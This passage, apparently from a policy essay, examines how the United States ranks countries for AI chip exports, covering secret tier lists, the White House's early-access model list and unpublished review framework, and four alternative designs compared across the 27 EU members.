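Nvidia and its distributors cannot apply a tier list they have not seen, because they have to know which countries need a licence. Secrecy could work only if every sale needed a licence and officials did not disclose how they decided, which would delay sales to countries that nobody suspects. It would also fit badly with American law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS quoted in its 2025 rule, says that the agency's rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

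Secret ranks also become public, as South Korea's place on the "sensitive" list did, and the exporter then has to explain both the rank and the attempt to hide it. In September 2026, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) revealed a request apparently meant for two companies. The reported reason, that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, is not especially insulting. But the British public heard it second-hand, in a story about their country losing a privilege.

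Secrecy can do harm even without a dramatic leak, as with the White House's list of companies with early access to new models. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". By July, Constantin was reporting that both OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for the partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

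On 1 August, the administration finished a framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, then previewed it to selected companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right called for it to be published, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. They argued that secrecy helped the biggest laboratories, since the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the text was still unpublished.

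The framework and the list of early users are separate, but outsiders did not know what was in either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the "trusted partner" programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that wanted a place had no published standard to work towards, so the list could not encourage better security in the way that a good ranking might. Companies left out could also suspect favouritism, whether or not there was any. The administration may have had a decent reason to hide the names, because a list of organisations with the best hacking tools would interest foreign spies, but that reason does not apply to the standard.

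The same distinction could work for countries. Woodward and Rogoyski urge governments that control leading models to "publish criteria and process", arguing that unexplained letters like the one in June 2026 push users towards rival suppliers. An exporter could publish its test, then give each government its own results and reasons in confidence. An Estonian official could still phone a Danish colleague to compare results, but newspapers would have no official league table to print, and each government would decide how much to tell its voters.

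### The 27 EU members under four designs

The numbers from January 2025 allow a comparison of four of these designs on the same countries. The original rule capped 17 EU members at about 50,000 chips each until the end of 2027 and left the other ten without limits. Together, the 17 could have imported some 850,000 chips, but Portugal could not have used Malta's share.

Treating the EU as one unit makes sense only if it goes in the top tier, because a shared cap of 50,000 chips would fill less than half of one of the EU's planned gigafactories. In the top tier, all 27 members could buy chips freely. Switzerland would then have more reason to complain, because Austria would join France, Germany and Italy in a tier above it.

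Site licensing could have applied the 2025 exemption for small orders, about 1,700 chips a year per buyer, in all 27 countries and required a licence on the same terms for every larger purchase. Poland had only about 5,000 advanced chips in total, so most of its universities could probably have kept buying chips without a licence. A German company building a cluster of 20,000 chips would have had to apply for a licence, whereas the original rule would have required only a certificate.

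The last design puts all 27 members through a published test every six months. Suppose a government passes if it checks where large shipments of chips end up and shares the results with Washington. The first review would fall in mid-November 2025, six months after the rule was due to apply. Nobody has published data showing who would pass, so suppose twelve of the 17 do and one of the original ten fails. Then 21 members would have no limit, and six would have a cap, a written reason for it and another chance to pass in May 2026.

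| Design | Who is restricted | Who ranks below an EU peer | Where diversion risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 17 members, at 50,000 chips each | The same 17 | Resale from the ten to the 17, with no customs checks between them |
| EU as one unit | Nobody | Nobody | The 17, which lose their caps |
| Site licensing | Large buyers in all 27 | Nobody officially, though slower approvals would reveal a rank | Small orders through shell companies |
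| Criteria, reviewed every six months | Six members, in this example | The same six | Members that pass on paper and enforce little |

Poland could have waited for a review without running short of chips. Sikorski's remark implied that it needed about 2,500 in six months, or 5% of the cap. If Poland still objected, it would be objecting to its rank, but it would know when that rank could change.

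Criteria would restrict fewer countries than the original split, but those few might be angrier, because six countries excluded while 21 qualify are more conspicuous than 17 excluded while ten qualify. The member that dropped out of the top group might be the angriest of all. If it were France, Washington would be tempted to declare that it had passed anyway. The other governments would notice, and the test would lose much of its value.

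Site licensing does the most to solve the problem of rank, and it moves the burden to the countries with the biggest plans. Its weakness is that shell companies could exploit the exemption for small orders, as PISM feared they might under the original rule. However, inspectors would learn far more about large sites in France and Germany than they would have under the original rule.

If Washington cared only about calming Europe, treating the EU as a single unit would be the best of the four options. But it is also the only option that would give governments no new reason to police resale. Putting the whole EU in the top tier and requiring licences for the largest sites everywhere might work better.

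### What the real proposals were meant to do

Most of the proposals and rules of 2025 and 2026 had other aims, in some cases increasing sales, and any reduction in offence would have been a by-product. On 16 March 2026, three days after the draft chip rule was dropped, the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm launched the American AI Exports Program. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the programme should not be treated as a replacement for the rule, since the two ran in parallel.

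| Proposal or rule | Main aim | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | Stop middle-tier countries drifting away from American technology | Adds a class, with a way up |
| Rinaldo in The Washington Times, May 2025 | Fair treatment of allies, and more sales | Moves Portugal and similar allies up, or ends the tiers |
| Commerce Department draft, early 2026 | Control of large orders, and investment in the United States | Ends the tiers by requiring approval everywhere |
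| American AI Exports Program, March 2026 | Sales | None directly |
| Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026 | Reliable access for allies' cyber defence | Exceptions for allies, on published criteria |
| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Enforcement | Names five countries as risks |

CSIS and Rinaldo come closest to addressing offence, and both mix it with commercial arguments. Much of Rinaldo's column is about Start Campus, a $40 billion data centre project in Portugal. Instead of a fairer list, she proposed agreements with individual governments, roughly what the Trump administration later pursued. Such deals remove the published ranking but reward whoever bargains best, and a small ally with nothing to invest may do worse than under a list.

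### Does any denial offend, whatever the wording?

A sceptic could say that these changes are only presentational, and that a government that cannot buy what its neighbour can buy will resent it however tactfully the annex is worded. South Korea's reaction to Group B supports this view, as does how quickly everyone saw through the neutral language of the 2025 rule. The aim of keeping middle-tier countries a generation behind was also part of the insult, and no wording could have made it welcome.

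Some denials offend more than others of the same size. CSIS distinguishes between telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" and telling it "you are not allowed to try". Few middle-tier countries would have built a leading model in either case, but CSIS argues that the prize has to seem within reach even for those who will never get it. A route to a higher tier can therefore reduce resentment even among governments that never use it. The June 2026 order also harmed allies more than the tiers had, but it did not draw the same complaints about rank.

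Even a change of wording sometimes reduces offence. The changes that won over Turkey and Brazil in 2011 had very little practical effect, but they gave each government something to tell its public. Renaming a tier does not do that, because ministers still have to explain why neighbouring countries are in a different one.

The sceptic has a stronger case about countries that mind the cost more than the rank. Malaysia's ministers talked about jobs and investment in November 2026, and presenting the tiers more politely would not finance a stalled data centre. Quicker licences would probably help such a country more than any of these changes to how it is ranked.
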